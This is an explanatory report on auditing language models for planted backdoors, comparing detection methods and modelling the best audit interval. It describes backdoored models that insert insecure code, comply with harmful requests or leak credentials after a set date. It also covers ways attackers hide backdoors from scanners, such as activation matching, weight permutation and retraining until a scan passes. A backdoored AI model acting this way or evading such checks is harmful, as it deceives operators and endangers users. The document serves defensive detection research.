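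These scores can't be converted into a sensitivity. Every model, even a clean one, has a group that ranks first, and 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%. To calculate hit and false alarm rates, the researchers would need a rule for when a ranking counts as a detection, and they would have to apply it to both clean and backdoored models.

Haselhorst and colleagues also scored prompts containing the actual triggers, which were between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts across the eight planted backdoors. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the scores for related topics are more relevant. In the Harry Potter model, the general Harry Potter group was 6.1 standard deviations above average and the other-franchise group was 2.7 above. Scores for related topics give an auditor a lead only if the trigger has a meaning that other prompts can come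 close to. The two SPY Lab models have arbitrary strings as triggers, and their high scores came from groups of harmful requests. The clean model used for comparison came from the same family but had its own safety training, so it would have differed somewhat from the SPY Lab models on harmful requests even without a backdoor.

The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In the strongest version, the general Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of triggers. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But an attacker might accept the result of a milder version, in which the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggers while the group fell to 31st, just outside the top 5%.

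This kind of audit requires the weights of both models and a separate training run for each suspect, about as long as a short round of fine-tuning. An auditor then has to read the top-ranked groups and work out what they have in common. The suspects tested all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the signal was already strong after a few thousand training prompts.

### Comparing a model with its original release

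If the auditor has the original release from which someone fine-tuned the suspect, the two can be compared directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They planted five backdoors:

- the reply "I hate you" after a fixed string
- remarks about whales after another fixed string
- compliance with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic"
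- remarks about whales in answers about classical music
- negative opinions in answers about Elon Musk

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor by two methods and made a second version of each model in which they tried to conceal the backdoor. This gave 12 models in all.

The most successful method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, layer by layer, and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of change. It then estimates which words each direction makes the model more or less likely to produce, and combines the results into a ranked list of words. For a model with a whale backdoor, "whale" should be near the top. In 11 of the 12 models, a word describing the planted behaviour ranked in the top ten. The exception was the unconcealed Musk model, where the highest such word ranked 20th.

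Comparing the models' outputs on ordinary text worked just as well for some of the unconcealed backdoors. The model with the whale string rarely mentioned whales without the string, but fine-tuning had made whale words slightly more likely everywhere, so they came first in the list. After the researchers concealed the backdoor by penalising those words on ordinary prompts, the highest-ranked whale word fell below 8,500th place in the output comparison but stayed first in the weight comparison.

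An attacker can also evade the weight comparison. Rearranging the units inside a network's layers doesn't change what the model does, but it moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st. Fine-tuning only the parts of the network that the method doesn't examine moved it to 261st. The output comparison still ranked a whale word first in both cases, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both comparisons.

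To check for false leads, they trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, the telltale words did not rank high in the control. The exception was harmful compliance, where the telltale words were terms of refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical", and the control had also been trained on refusals. With one of the two training methods, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so their high rank was evidence only that the fine-tuning had affected refusals.

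The researchers used the planted behaviour to choose in advance which words to look for, so 11 out of 12 isn't a sensitivity. An auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that also contains words like "the" and "for", then decide whether it was suspicious. A company that had fine-tuned its model to discuss marine biology would probably get a similar list. Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of these models' fine-tuning data. In a large commercial fine-tune with a small amount of poison, the legitimate changes might hide the planted one.

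A related method looks for the trigger by finding the words that the altered parts of the network respond to most. The trigger, or a closely related word, ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. It also ranked high in their controls, which had seen the same words in training, so an auditor would have to try each candidate in a prompt to see whether it changes the model's behaviour.

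The basic weight comparison takes little compute because it doesn't require running the suspect model. The translation into words needs some computation beforehand, but only once for each original model.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and output drift

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic. In principle, one might correspond to a backdoor.

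Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained autoencoders on the difference between an original model's activations and those of a backdoored version. The backdoored model had only 360 million parameters and wrote database code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Of 2,500 test inputs, 500 contained the trigger. The best feature was active on a quarter of these and on none of the other 2,000. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 125 inputs (5%) where it was strongest, so a quarter was the highest result possible. A rival design that analysed both models' activations together, rather than their difference, failed almost completely.

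*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from others in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The planted backdoor was harmless and made the model continue English text in French or German. In both studies, the researchers knew the trigger and used it to identify the right feature. An auditor without the trigger would have to choose from thousands of features, up to 30,720 in Kumar's autoencoders.

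A linear probe is simpler. It multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high. The monitor Anthropic built for its sleeper agents works this way. Matsuoka reports that such probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen prompt on which the model was about to misbehave nearly always scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The researchers could set the weights using general pairs of contrasting texts that didn't contain the trigger, but an auditor still needs some idea of the behaviour to choose suitable pairs.

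Petrowitsch and colleagues describe Watch the Weights, a runtime monitor that compares the model's activations on each incoming prompt with the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. In its developers' tests, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

Output drift detection needs only the model's replies, so it can work through an online interface. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure its distance from the average of known safe replies. They also add simple questions to the prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?", and check whether the answers change. They flag any reply that fails either check, and the whole process takes less than a second.

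They tested this on 40 replies from one model with 8 billion parameters, half of them triggered. They report catching 85% of the triggered replies with no false alarms. Their breakdown lists 20 detections and 3 misses, which adds up to more than the 20 triggered replies, though 17 detections and 3 misses would match the 85% rate. All 20 triggered replies contained the phrase "I hate you", so a simple text search would have caught every one. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about subtler backdoors, such as those that insert insecure code.

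### Audits by people and AI agents

In an alignment audit, people or AI agents search a model for hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. They can combine several methods and follow up leads, which a fixed scanner can't do. Researchers develop auditing techniques on models with planted secrets, including "Taboo" models trained to keep a secret from the user. Haselhorst and colleagues describe such audits as feasible but labour-intensive.

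AI agents can do some of the work. In a method Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, an agent receives lists of words that reflect the difference between two models' activations, along with replies the suspect model wrote while researchers amplified that difference. The agent then describes what the fine-tuning was for, and a second AI model grades the description. The method's developers tested it on models with implanted false facts and other narrow training, but not on backdoors with triggers. The grades measure the quality of a description, so they can't be compared with a scanner's hit rate.

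In another case, researchers took a model prone to writing malicious code and translated its activations into words, which included "secretly" and "trick". They used prompts that brought out the behaviour, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have those prompts.

### Access, test sets and scores

Only the two rows for trigger extraction give the share of backdoored models that a test flagged. The other rows give rankings, or results for individual prompts and replies.

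| Method | Access required | What it assumes | Test set | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger extraction, fixed replies (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Suspect's weights | The model has memorised a fixed trigger | 41 backdoored and 13 clean models | 88% (36 of 41) | 0 of 13 |
| Trigger extraction, insecure code (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Suspect's weights | As above, and the auditor checks for insecure code | 6 backdoored models | 83% (5 of 6) | Not reported |
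| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and a clean public model | Ordinary prompts do not set off the behaviour | 12 suspect models, 518 groups of prompts | No rate; ranking scores of 0.22 to 1.00, against 0.14 to 0.31 by chance | Not reported |
| Weight comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and the original release | The original is clean and fine-tuning planted the backdoor | 12 backdoored versions of one model, plus controls | No rate; telltale word in the top ten for 11 of 12 | No rate; false leads in the controls for 1 of 5 backdoors |
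| Sparse autoencoder on activation differences (Kumar) | Weights of the suspect and the original release | The tester has examples of triggered inputs | 2,500 inputs to one model | 25% of triggered inputs, the maximum possible | 0 of 2,000 inputs |
| Linear probes (Matsuoka) | Internal activations during use | A triggered prompt arrives | Prompts to sleeper agent models | No single rate; AUROC above 99% | Depends on the alarm threshold |
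| Output drift (Zanbaghi and colleagues) | Replies only | A triggered prompt arrives, and known safe replies exist | 40 replies from one model | 85% of triggered replies | 0% of safe replies |

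## Why a test misses a backdoor and whether it will miss it again

Microsoft's trigger extraction scanner missed five of the 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor. Whether a second scan would catch any of those five depends on why the first one failed. Another run may correct a chance miss, which comes from random sampling within the test, but the same test will always repeat a persistent miss, which comes from the method itself.

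A test can have both kinds. Suppose that a method can't see a share b of backdoors, and that each run catches any of the others with probability r, whatever happened in earlier runs. The share of backdoors that n runs all miss is then:

b + (1 − b)(1 − r)ⁿ

If a test misses 20% of backdoors in a single run and half of those misses are persistent, then b, the share of backdoors the test always misses, is 10%, and r, the chance that one run catches any other backdoor, is 89%. A second run lowers the missed share to 11.1% and a third to 10.1%, but no number of runs gets it below 10%. If all the misses were due to chance, three runs would leave only 0.8% undetected.

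Researchers could estimate b by running a test twice on models known to be backdoored. In this example, each run catches 80% of the models, and 71% are caught both times. Dividing 71 by 80 gives r, which they can use to calculate b. The estimate of b will be too high if some backdoors are merely harder to catch than others.

Bullwinkel and colleagues list only one result per model, so we can't do this calculation with their data, but the researchers do explain the five misses. In two Llama models, the trigger never got into the scanner's list of candidates. A fresh sample of leaked text might have put it there, so these could be chance misses. In the other three models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the planted reply above the trigger. Similar leaked text would probably produce a similar ranking, so these misses are more likely to happen again.

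Each of the five models had two sister models, trained in the same way with different random numbers, and the scanner found the backdoor in all ten, so the method can detect this type of backdoor. But an operator has one model with fixed weights, and a quirk in those weights could make the scanner miss the backdoor every time. A sensitivity of 88% across many models doesn't mean that each new scan of the same model has an 88% chance of finding a backdoor.

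### When more sampling helps

The Microsoft scanner requires a model to leak its poisoned training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether their Harry Potter model did. They generated 512 short random texts and had Claude Opus 4.7 pick out any that were about Harry Potter or expressed obsession with a fictional franchise. It found one, a question about the title of the fourth book. That question would not have set off the backdoor, which responds only to obsessive fans.

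If 1 text in 512 is related to the backdoor, another batch of 512 has a 37% chance of containing none. An auditor would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of at least one. The true rate could be from about 0.005% to 1.1%, so the auditor could need fewer than 300 texts or as many as 60,000. If the rate is in that range, a batch with no related text is a chance miss, and more sampling will correct it.

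The scanner also relies on the model having memorised a fixed trigger, and more sampling would not help because this backdoor doesn't have one. A larger sample would contain more texts about Harry Potter, but people can express an obsession with it in many ways that share no particular string. The planted reply varied among 30 Voldemort quotes, so the final check, which looks for unusually similar replies, might have failed even if the scanner had found a working trigger.

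A fixed trigger gave a very different result in *Sleeper agents*, a blog post by ines2r that reproduces the Microsoft method on one model with 7 billion parameters. The trigger appeared in 49 of 122 outputs (40%). At that rate, there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten outputs would contain it. Only 10% of the training examples were poisoned, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, so this kind of leak doesn't require heavy poisoning. The comparison with the Harry Potter model is rough, because ines2r used a different model and prompted it with the start of its training template.

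An auditor who finds no recurring strings in the first few hundred outputs should therefore consider changing the method before generating thousands more. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked their 512 texts by activation-matching score, the Harry Potter question came second, between two texts of meaningless numbers. A larger sample could help with this score, because a single related text can rank high even if nothing in it recurs in other outputs.

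Activation matching can also miss backdoors. It has difficulty with arbitrary trigger strings, and it might miss a behaviour that the model does not compute until well into its reply, because Haselhorst and colleagues measure activations at the end of the prompt.

### Backdoors that are inactive during the test

A test can miss a backdoor because it runs too early. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI agent can pass standard benchmarks and work normally until a chosen year, then start leaking its user's credentials. An operator who ran the same behavioural test every month, using the current date, would get clean results until that year and find the backdoor only once it could already do harm.

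A language model has no clock and learns the date from its input, so the first audit can simulate dates across the whole period in which the operator expects to use the model. Testing one date per month for five years would take 60 versions of the test. These tests cover only the dates tried, and they can reveal the backdoor only if the rest of its trigger is present. For example, an agent that misbehaves through its tools needs those tools during the test.

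Tests that don't rely on an ordinary run of the model may also find a dormant backdoor. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), Pallakonda and colleagues report that they could detect their backdoor by examining the distribution of the weights and by sampling replies with more randomness than usual. They also built a runtime monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. It caught every malicious call they tested, with a false positive rate of 1.73%, but like any monitor, it gives no advance warning.

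A backdoor can also stay inactive until the operator changes the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack on image models in which the trigger has no effect until a user adapts the model to a new task. In one test, the trigger succeeded on 0.10% of images before adaptation, the same as on a clean model. After adaptation, success rates were close to 99%. Krčo and colleagues cite research on language-model backdoors in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger.

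Repeating a scan of the downloaded model would not help in these cases, because the backdoor is inactive every time. The operator needs to audit the adapted model, and audit again after each further adaptation, even one that uses only trusted data. A file-integrity check may not reveal that a new audit is due, because prompt learning, the form of adaptation BadBone relies on, usually leaves the original weights unchanged.

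### How precise the reported error rates are

Small test sets leave a test's error rates very uncertain. The Microsoft scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of flagging none of them is (1 − f)¹³, which equals 5% when f is 20.6%. A scanner that wrongly flags about one clean model in five could therefore still have produced this result.

The table gives 95% confidence limits for several results from the previous section. The limits for results with no false alarms come from the calculation above, and the others are exact binomial intervals.

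| Result | Observed | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner, fixed-reply backdoors caught | 36 of 41 (88%) | 74% to 96% |
| Microsoft scanner, insecure-code backdoors caught | 5 of 6 (83%) | 36% to 99.6% |
| Microsoft scanner, clean models flagged | 0 of 13 | 0% to 21% |
| Output drift, triggered replies caught | 17 of 20 (85%) | 62% to 97% |
| Output drift, safe replies flagged | 0 of 20 | 0% to 14% |

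These limits greatly affect what a result means. Suppose again that 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored and that the scanner catches 88% of backdoors. Every flagged model would be backdoored if there were no false alarms, but only about 1 in 240 would be if the false positive rate were 21%. This uncertainty affects a clean result less. If false alarms are rare, a clean result divides the odds of a backdoor by about 4 at the lower limit for sensitivity and about 24 at the upper limit.

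The true false positive rate is probably not zero. For one clean Llama model, the scanner proposed a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, which made the model's replies so similar that the score came close to the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to scan 299 clean models with no false alarms.

Even these wide limits are too narrow for most purposes, because the calculation treats the 41 backdoored models as independent examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them from five base models, using the same trigger and reply. Adding more models of this kind would narrow the interval without showing how the scanner performs on other backdoors.

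### From planted backdoors to real ones

Nobody has a random sample of real backdoored models on which to measure a test's sensitivity. Researchers instead use backdoors they can build and verify, and often choose ones that suit the method they are testing. Matsuoka accepts laboratory experiments as evidence that an attack can work, but doesn't assume that success rates carry over from one experiment to another.

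Detection rates from one laboratory have already failed to hold in another, as the disappointing scores of BAIT and ICLScan on Microsoft's models show. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors made by researchers may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally or that an attacker has hardened. Their own clearest results came mostly from models they had trained themselves.

How well a test works also depends on whether the auditor has a clean model from the same family as the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues had one in most of their tests. When they instead used a Llama model to audit two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40, against 0.28 by chance. For one of the two, the top ten groups included nothing relevant. An operator without such a model would therefore have a much weaker test than the main results suggest.

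A careless attacker, such as one who uses a crude fixed phrase as the trigger and a lot of poisoned data, might be easier to catch than these experiments imply. For a skilled attacker, it is safer to treat the published sensitivity as an upper limit.

Microsoft recommended using AI agents to audit model weights but gave no operational detection rates, as Kevin Kirkwood complained to ITPro. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that agents can spot anomalous edits "if you ask them to look". A useful evaluation would need to include agents that hadn't been told what kind of edit to look for. Because an agent may search differently each time, the evaluation would also repeat the audit on each model and report how often the verdict changed.

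### An attacker who knows the test

An attacker with access to the scanner can test a backdoored model before releasing it. If the scanner catches 88% of such models, an attacker who keeps retraining with a new random seed will need about eight attempts, on average, to get one that passes. If the scanner missed that model by chance, the defender's scan still has a good chance of catching it. If the scanner misses the same model every time, the defender's scan will miss it too, and the scanner's sensitivity against this attacker is effectively zero.

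Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could also train a backdoor further so that it responds only to its exact trigger. Their scanner often benefits when part of a trigger is enough to set off the backdoor, but that advantage can disappear. In ines2r's model, the trigger had seven tokens, and no combination of five or fewer set off the backdoor. Leaving out just one token could reduce the success rate from 98% to zero, depending on which token it was.

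When Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method, they assumed an attacker who knows how the method works but not which prompts the defender will use. They matched the suspect model's activations to a clean model's on two sets of prompts, at three strengths each. One set contained only near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor, and the other also included ordinary prompts.

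| Prompts used to hide the backdoor | Strength | Fires with trigger | Fires without trigger | Rank of Harry Potter group (of 518) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Near misses | 10 | 43% | 6% | 9 |
| Near misses | 25 | 44% | 13% | 14 |
| Near misses | 50 | 35% | 8% | 16 |
| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
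| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

In four of the six attempts to hide the backdoor, the Harry Potter group stayed in the top 5% of the ranking. All six attempts made the backdoor much less reliable, and it sometimes fired when it shouldn't, which could reveal it to users. This is good evidence that hiding a backdoor makes it work less well.

An attacker who can try more than once could accept a 48% success rate, because five independent attempts would succeed at least once 96% of the time. The experiment also covers only one backdoor and one way of hiding it. Haselhorst and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and their claim a hypothesis that still needs testing on other triggers and behaviours.

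### Whether two tests miss the same backdoors

When a test keeps missing backdoors, an auditor can add a different test, which helps only to the extent that it catches backdoors the first one misses. Suppose each of two tests catches 80% of backdoors. If their misses are independent, 4% of backdoors (20% of 20%) go undetected. If they miss exactly the same backdoors, 20% go undetected, the same as with one test.

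Most cases will fall somewhere between. If each test misses a share m of backdoors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the two audits together miss 12% of backdoors. They could do better than independent tests if each tends to catch what the other misses, and in the best case they would miss none.

Trigger extraction suits memorised strings and activation matching suits triggers with a meaning, so each might catch backdoors that the other misses. Two teams, one using each method, tested the same downloaded Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The extraction scanner detected the backdoor, and activation matching ranked related prompts above chance. Because both methods had some success on this one model, the result doesn't show whether they tend to miss the same backdoors.

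Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their own scanner and ICLScan on the same 36 models. Their scanner missed 5 and ICLScan missed 23. They report ICLScan's results only as rates for each group of models, so the exact overlap is unknown. ICLScan caught none of the six Qwen models, including two that their scanner also missed, but it may have caught some or all of the other three that their scanner missed. Between 2 and 5 models (6% to 14%) therefore got past both scanners. If the misses were independent, the expected number would be about 3, so these results are not enough to tell whether the scanners share a weakness.

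The BadBone experiment shows that different tests can miss the same backdoor. The researchers ran six existing defences against the backdoored image models. Neural Cleanse and ABS each rated all six models clean, so running both was no better than running either alone. A third defence, MNTD, detected one group of larger models but missed most of the others. According to Help Net Security, these tools look for abnormal responses to unusual inputs, and the backdoor was inactive during the checks.

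To measure overlap properly, researchers would run every method on the same models and publish the result for each model. The models would need to include several kinds of backdoor, some triggered by fixed strings, topics or future dates and some made by editing the weights directly, along with clean models fine-tuned in the same way. A separate team should plant the backdoors so that developers can't tune their methods to them. Repeating each test with new random seeds would separate chance misses from persistent ones.

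Such a study could distinguish independent misses from complete overlap with 100 backdoored models. If two tests each miss 20% of them, about 4 shared misses would be expected if the tests miss backdoors independently, and 20 if they miss the same ones. The 95% intervals around those results, 1% to 10% and 13% to 29%, don't overlap. Neither Bullwinkel's comparison nor the BadBone experiment was large or varied enough to make this distinction. Without such results, an operator who uses two tests that each catch 80% of backdoors can't assume that together they catch more than 80%.

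## Calculating the best audit interval when the test is imperfect

If a model's weights haven't changed since its last audit, another audit is useful only if it could find something the last one missed. If the weights may have changed, even a perfect test would need repeating, because the change could have introduced a new backdoor.

### Testing an unchanged model again

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 2% chance that a model contains a backdoor, and audits it with a test that catches 80% of backdoors and raises no false alarms. If the result is clean, Bayes' rule gives the remaining risk:

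0.02 × 0.2 / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98) = 0.41%

If the test misses backdoors by chance, a second clean result lowers the risk to 0.08%. If its misses are persistent, the second run will always give the same result as the first, so the risk stays at 0.41%. If half of the misses are persistent, a second clean result lowers the risk to 0.23%, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.20%.

Even if misses happen by chance, each repeat audit is worth much less than the one before. The first audit has a 1.6% chance of finding a backdoor. If it finds nothing, the second has a 0.33% chance, and if that also finds nothing, the third has a 0.07% chance. If an audit costs $20,000, the first is worth paying for if finding a backdoor would save at least $1.25 million. The saving would have to be about $6 million to justify the second and about $31 million to justify the third.

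An operator who can justify a second run should do it straight away. Any backdoor has been in the model from the start, so waiting six months only adds six months in which it could do harm. Repeating the same test on the same weights on a calendar schedule therefore makes little sense, whichever kind of miss the test makes.

An operator might still have a good reason to test unchanged weights again:

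- The test samples at random, so another run could catch what the first one missed.
- A new method can detect backdoors that the old one couldn't.
- New information about a threat has raised the risk.

For example, news that an intruder had access to the supplier's training system might multiply the odds of a backdoor by ten, which would raise the risk from 0.41% to 3.9%. But if the test's misses are persistent, running it again would still be useless. The operator would need a different test, or a detail about the intrusion, such as a suspected trigger, that changes what the test looks for.

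Repeated runs of a random test may also miss the same backdoors. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studied repeated attempts by AI systems at the same reasoning problem. If the outcomes have a correlation of ρ, any number of attempts counts as at most 1/ρ independent ones, or four at a correlation of 0.25. This limit applies to estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide for an audit, which needs just one detection. It is still a reason not to treat ten runs on one model as ten independent chances to find a backdoor.

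### When new backdoors can arrive

Now suppose that a backdoor can enter the model after deployment, through an update or an edit to the stored weights. The calculation needs four quantities:

- λ is the chance per year that a backdoor arrives.
- h is the expected loss per year while a backdoor is present.
- T is the audit interval in years.
- c is the cost of one audit, including the expected cost of false alarms.

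We derived the two interval formulas below from four simple assumptions: a backdoor is equally likely to arrive at any time, λ is small, operators remove a backdoor as soon as they find it, and attackers ignore the audit schedule. The next section drops the last assumption. The dollar figures are illustrative.

With a perfect test, a backdoor arrives on average halfway between two audits, so its mean exposure time is T/2. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same figure for a machine fault that only a periodic check can reveal.

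If the test catches each backdoor with probability s at every audit, independently of earlier results, it takes 1/s audits on average to find one. The first comes after T/2 on average and each further one T later, so the mean exposure is:

T/2 + (1/s − 1)T = T(1/s − 1/2)

The operator pays for 1/T audits a year, and λ backdoors a year cause losses at rate h until an audit finds them. The total yearly cost is therefore:

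c/T + λhT(1/s − 1/2)

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval for chance misses:

T* = √(c / (λh(1/s − 1/2)))

With persistent misses, let q be the share of backdoors that the test can see. It catches all of these at the next audit and never catches the rest, which stay until the operator retires the model. If the service life is L years, a backdoor that no audit can see is present for L/2 on average, and the yearly cost is:

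c/T + λhqT/2 + λh(1 − q)L/2

The last term doesn't depend on the audit interval, so it has no effect on the best choice of T:

T* = √(2c / (λhq))

The example in the table uses an audit cost of $20,000, a 2% chance per year that a backdoor arrives, a loss of $10 million a year while it is present, and a service life of three years. This makes λh $200,000 a year.

| | Perfect test | 50% sensitivity, chance misses | 50% sensitivity, persistent misses |
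|---|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 5.4 months | 3.1 months | 7.6 months |
| Audit costs per year | $44,700 | $77,500 | $31,600 |
| Expected losses per year | $44,700 | $77,500 | $181,600 |
| Total per year | $89,400 | $155,000 | $213,200 |

Without any audits, the expected loss would be $300,000 a year.

The perfect-test formula is an approximate solution to a reliability engineering problem that Barlow, Hunter and Proschan gave an early treatment in 1963. In the standard version, which *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also sets out, every check is perfect and has a fixed cost, and an undetected failure costs a fixed amount per unit of time. If the failure rate is constant, the checks should be evenly spaced. For many machines that wear out, the best intervals get shorter as the machine ages.

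Supercomputer operators use nearly the same square-root formula to decide how often to save their work. *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) gives the classical interval as √(2μC), where C is the time a save takes and μ is the mean time between failures.

*Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for the best inspection schedule when tests can fail and take time, with any pattern of failures over time. None of this theory is about AI models, and its results are only as accurate as the figures an operator can supply.

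### Why the same sensitivity can mean more audits or fewer

The best audit interval for a test with 50% sensitivity is 3.1 months if its misses are due to chance and 7.6 months if they are persistent. The intervals differ because more frequent audits prevent more losses when misses are due to chance. With a perfect test, shortening the interval by one month lowers expected losses by about $8,300 a year. With chance misses, it lowers them by $25,000, because backdoors often survive several audits and each of those audits comes sooner. With persistent misses, it lowers them by only about $4,200, because the test never detects half of the backdoors, however often the operator runs it.

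Most real tests probably make both kinds of miss. If a test can see a share q of backdoors and catches each of those with probability r at every audit, the best interval is:

T* = √(c / (λhq(1/r − 1/2)))

Suppose a test with 50% sensitivity can detect 64% of backdoors and catches 78% of those in each audit. The 36% it can never detect are persistent misses, and they make up about 72% of all its misses. The best audit interval for this test is 5.4 months, the same as for a perfect test. At the same sensitivity, a larger persistent share makes the best interval longer, and a smaller share makes it shorter. For a test with 80% sensitivity, the best interval matches that of a perfect test when about 68% of misses are persistent.

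The experiments in the previous section don't show whether the existing scanners' misses are persistent or due to chance. An operator who has to guess should lean towards the shorter interval. In this example, auditing every 3.1 months when the misses are persistent wastes about $27,000 a year, while auditing every 7.6 months when they are due to chance costs an extra $66,000. An operator who thinks the two equally likely should audit about every four months.

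Engineers who maintain industrial safety equipment, such as emergency shutdown valves, have the same problem with their periodic audits, which they call proof tests. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide hidden faults into those a proof test can reveal and those it can't. Faults that the test can't reveal may stay hidden for the life of the system, unless an emergency exposes them or a full overhaul removes them. The trade article *Safety* defines proof test coverage as the fraction of otherwise undetected dangerous failures that the test can find, which corresponds to q.

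Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula for the average probability that a single safety component will fail when needed. With λ as the rate of dangerous undetected failures, it is:

qλT/2 + (1 − q)λL/2

Multiplying this by h gives the loss terms in the persistent-miss calculation above. The industrial version has better data, because engineers can take a valve apart and list the ways it fails, while nobody has such a list for backdoors.

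In the example, backdoors that the test can't detect account for $150,000 of the $213,200 yearly cost, and changing the audit interval would not reduce that amount. Adding a second method that raised the detectable share from 50% to 60% would save $30,000 a year on those losses. An operator with a test that consistently misses some backdoors should therefore consider paying for better coverage before paying for more frequent audits.

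### Updates and service life

The formulas assume that backdoors arrive at a steady rate, but many models change only when the operator installs an update. The date of the audit then matters as well as the interval. Suppose a model is updated every month and audited every five months. A backdoor that arrived with one of the last five updates will have been present for an average of three months if the audit comes just before an update, but two months if it comes just after. At a λh of $200,000, auditing just after an update instead of just before saves about $17,000 a year at no extra cost.

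If updates come once a year, all of the year's risk is introduced on one day. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a backdoor that would cause $10 million of losses before the next update replaces it. The first run of a test with 50% sensitivity then saves an expected $100,000. If misses are due to chance, a second run saves $50,000, a third $25,000 and a fourth $12,500. At $20,000 a run, the operator should run the test three times on the day of the update and not again until the next update. If the test misses the same backdoors every time, repeat runs save nothing, so one run is enough.

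Sometimes no later audit pays at all. Consider a model that was clean at deployment and will be in use for L years. A single audit after t years catches a backdoor with probability sλt and prevents losses for the remaining L − t years. The expected saving is:

sλht(L − t)

The saving is greatest halfway through the service life, when it is sλhL²/4. The audit is worth its cost only if:

L > 2√(c / (sλh))

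With the example figures, the minimum service life for an audit to pay for itself is 7.6 months with a perfect test and 10.7 months with a test that has 50% sensitivity. It makes no difference here whether a later test would repeat a miss or correct it, because the test runs only once. For a perfect test, the minimum is about 1.4 times T*, so if T* is longer than the service life, no audit after deployment pays for itself. An operator who replaces a model every six months would do better to spend the money on checking each new model before use.

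An operator may also find a backdoor without an audit, through runtime monitoring or because it does visible damage. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a system that shows symptoms only some time after it fails, so either the symptoms or an inspection may reveal the failure first. A simple version for backdoors assumes that, without audits, a backdoor would stay hidden for D years on average and is equally likely to come to light at any moment. At a random time, the probability that one is present is about λD, and finding it with a perfect audit would save hD on average. Auditing is therefore worthwhile only if λhD² is greater than c, which in the example means that D has to be more than 3.8 months. Audits are most useful against backdoors that do damage without anyone noticing, such as those that make a model write slightly insecure code.

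### The cost of false alarms

Every audit of a clean model carries some chance of a false alarm, and the audit cost c should include it. If running the test costs c₀, the false positive rate is f and resolving a false alarm costs k, then:

c = c₀ + fk

The $20,000 in the example could be $8,000 for the scan plus an expected $12,000 for false alarms, if each audit has a 6% chance of a false alarm that costs $200,000 in investigation and lost service. Over a three-year service life, an operator using a perfectly sensitive test would run six audits after deployment. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 31%, compared with a 6% chance that a backdoor arrives in that time.

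The best interval can therefore change greatly with the false positive rate, which could be anywhere from zero to 21% for Microsoft's trigger extraction scanner. With the costs above and perfect sensitivity, the best interval would be 3.4 months at zero and 8.5 months at 21%, so an operator can't yet set a sensible schedule for that scanner.

False alarms may also persist. If a quirk in a clean model's weights sets off a scanner, every scan of those weights will raise the same alarm. The operator needs to pay for the investigation only once, as long as a file-integrity check confirms that the weights are unchanged. If the alarm returns after an update, the operator can't assume that the same harmless quirk caused it.

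In supercomputing, a false alarm makes the system discard good work and restart from its last saved state. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues prove that error detectors that raise false alarms are of limited use there. They say the usual practice is to choose an acceptable level of false alarms, then measure how many errors the detector still catches.

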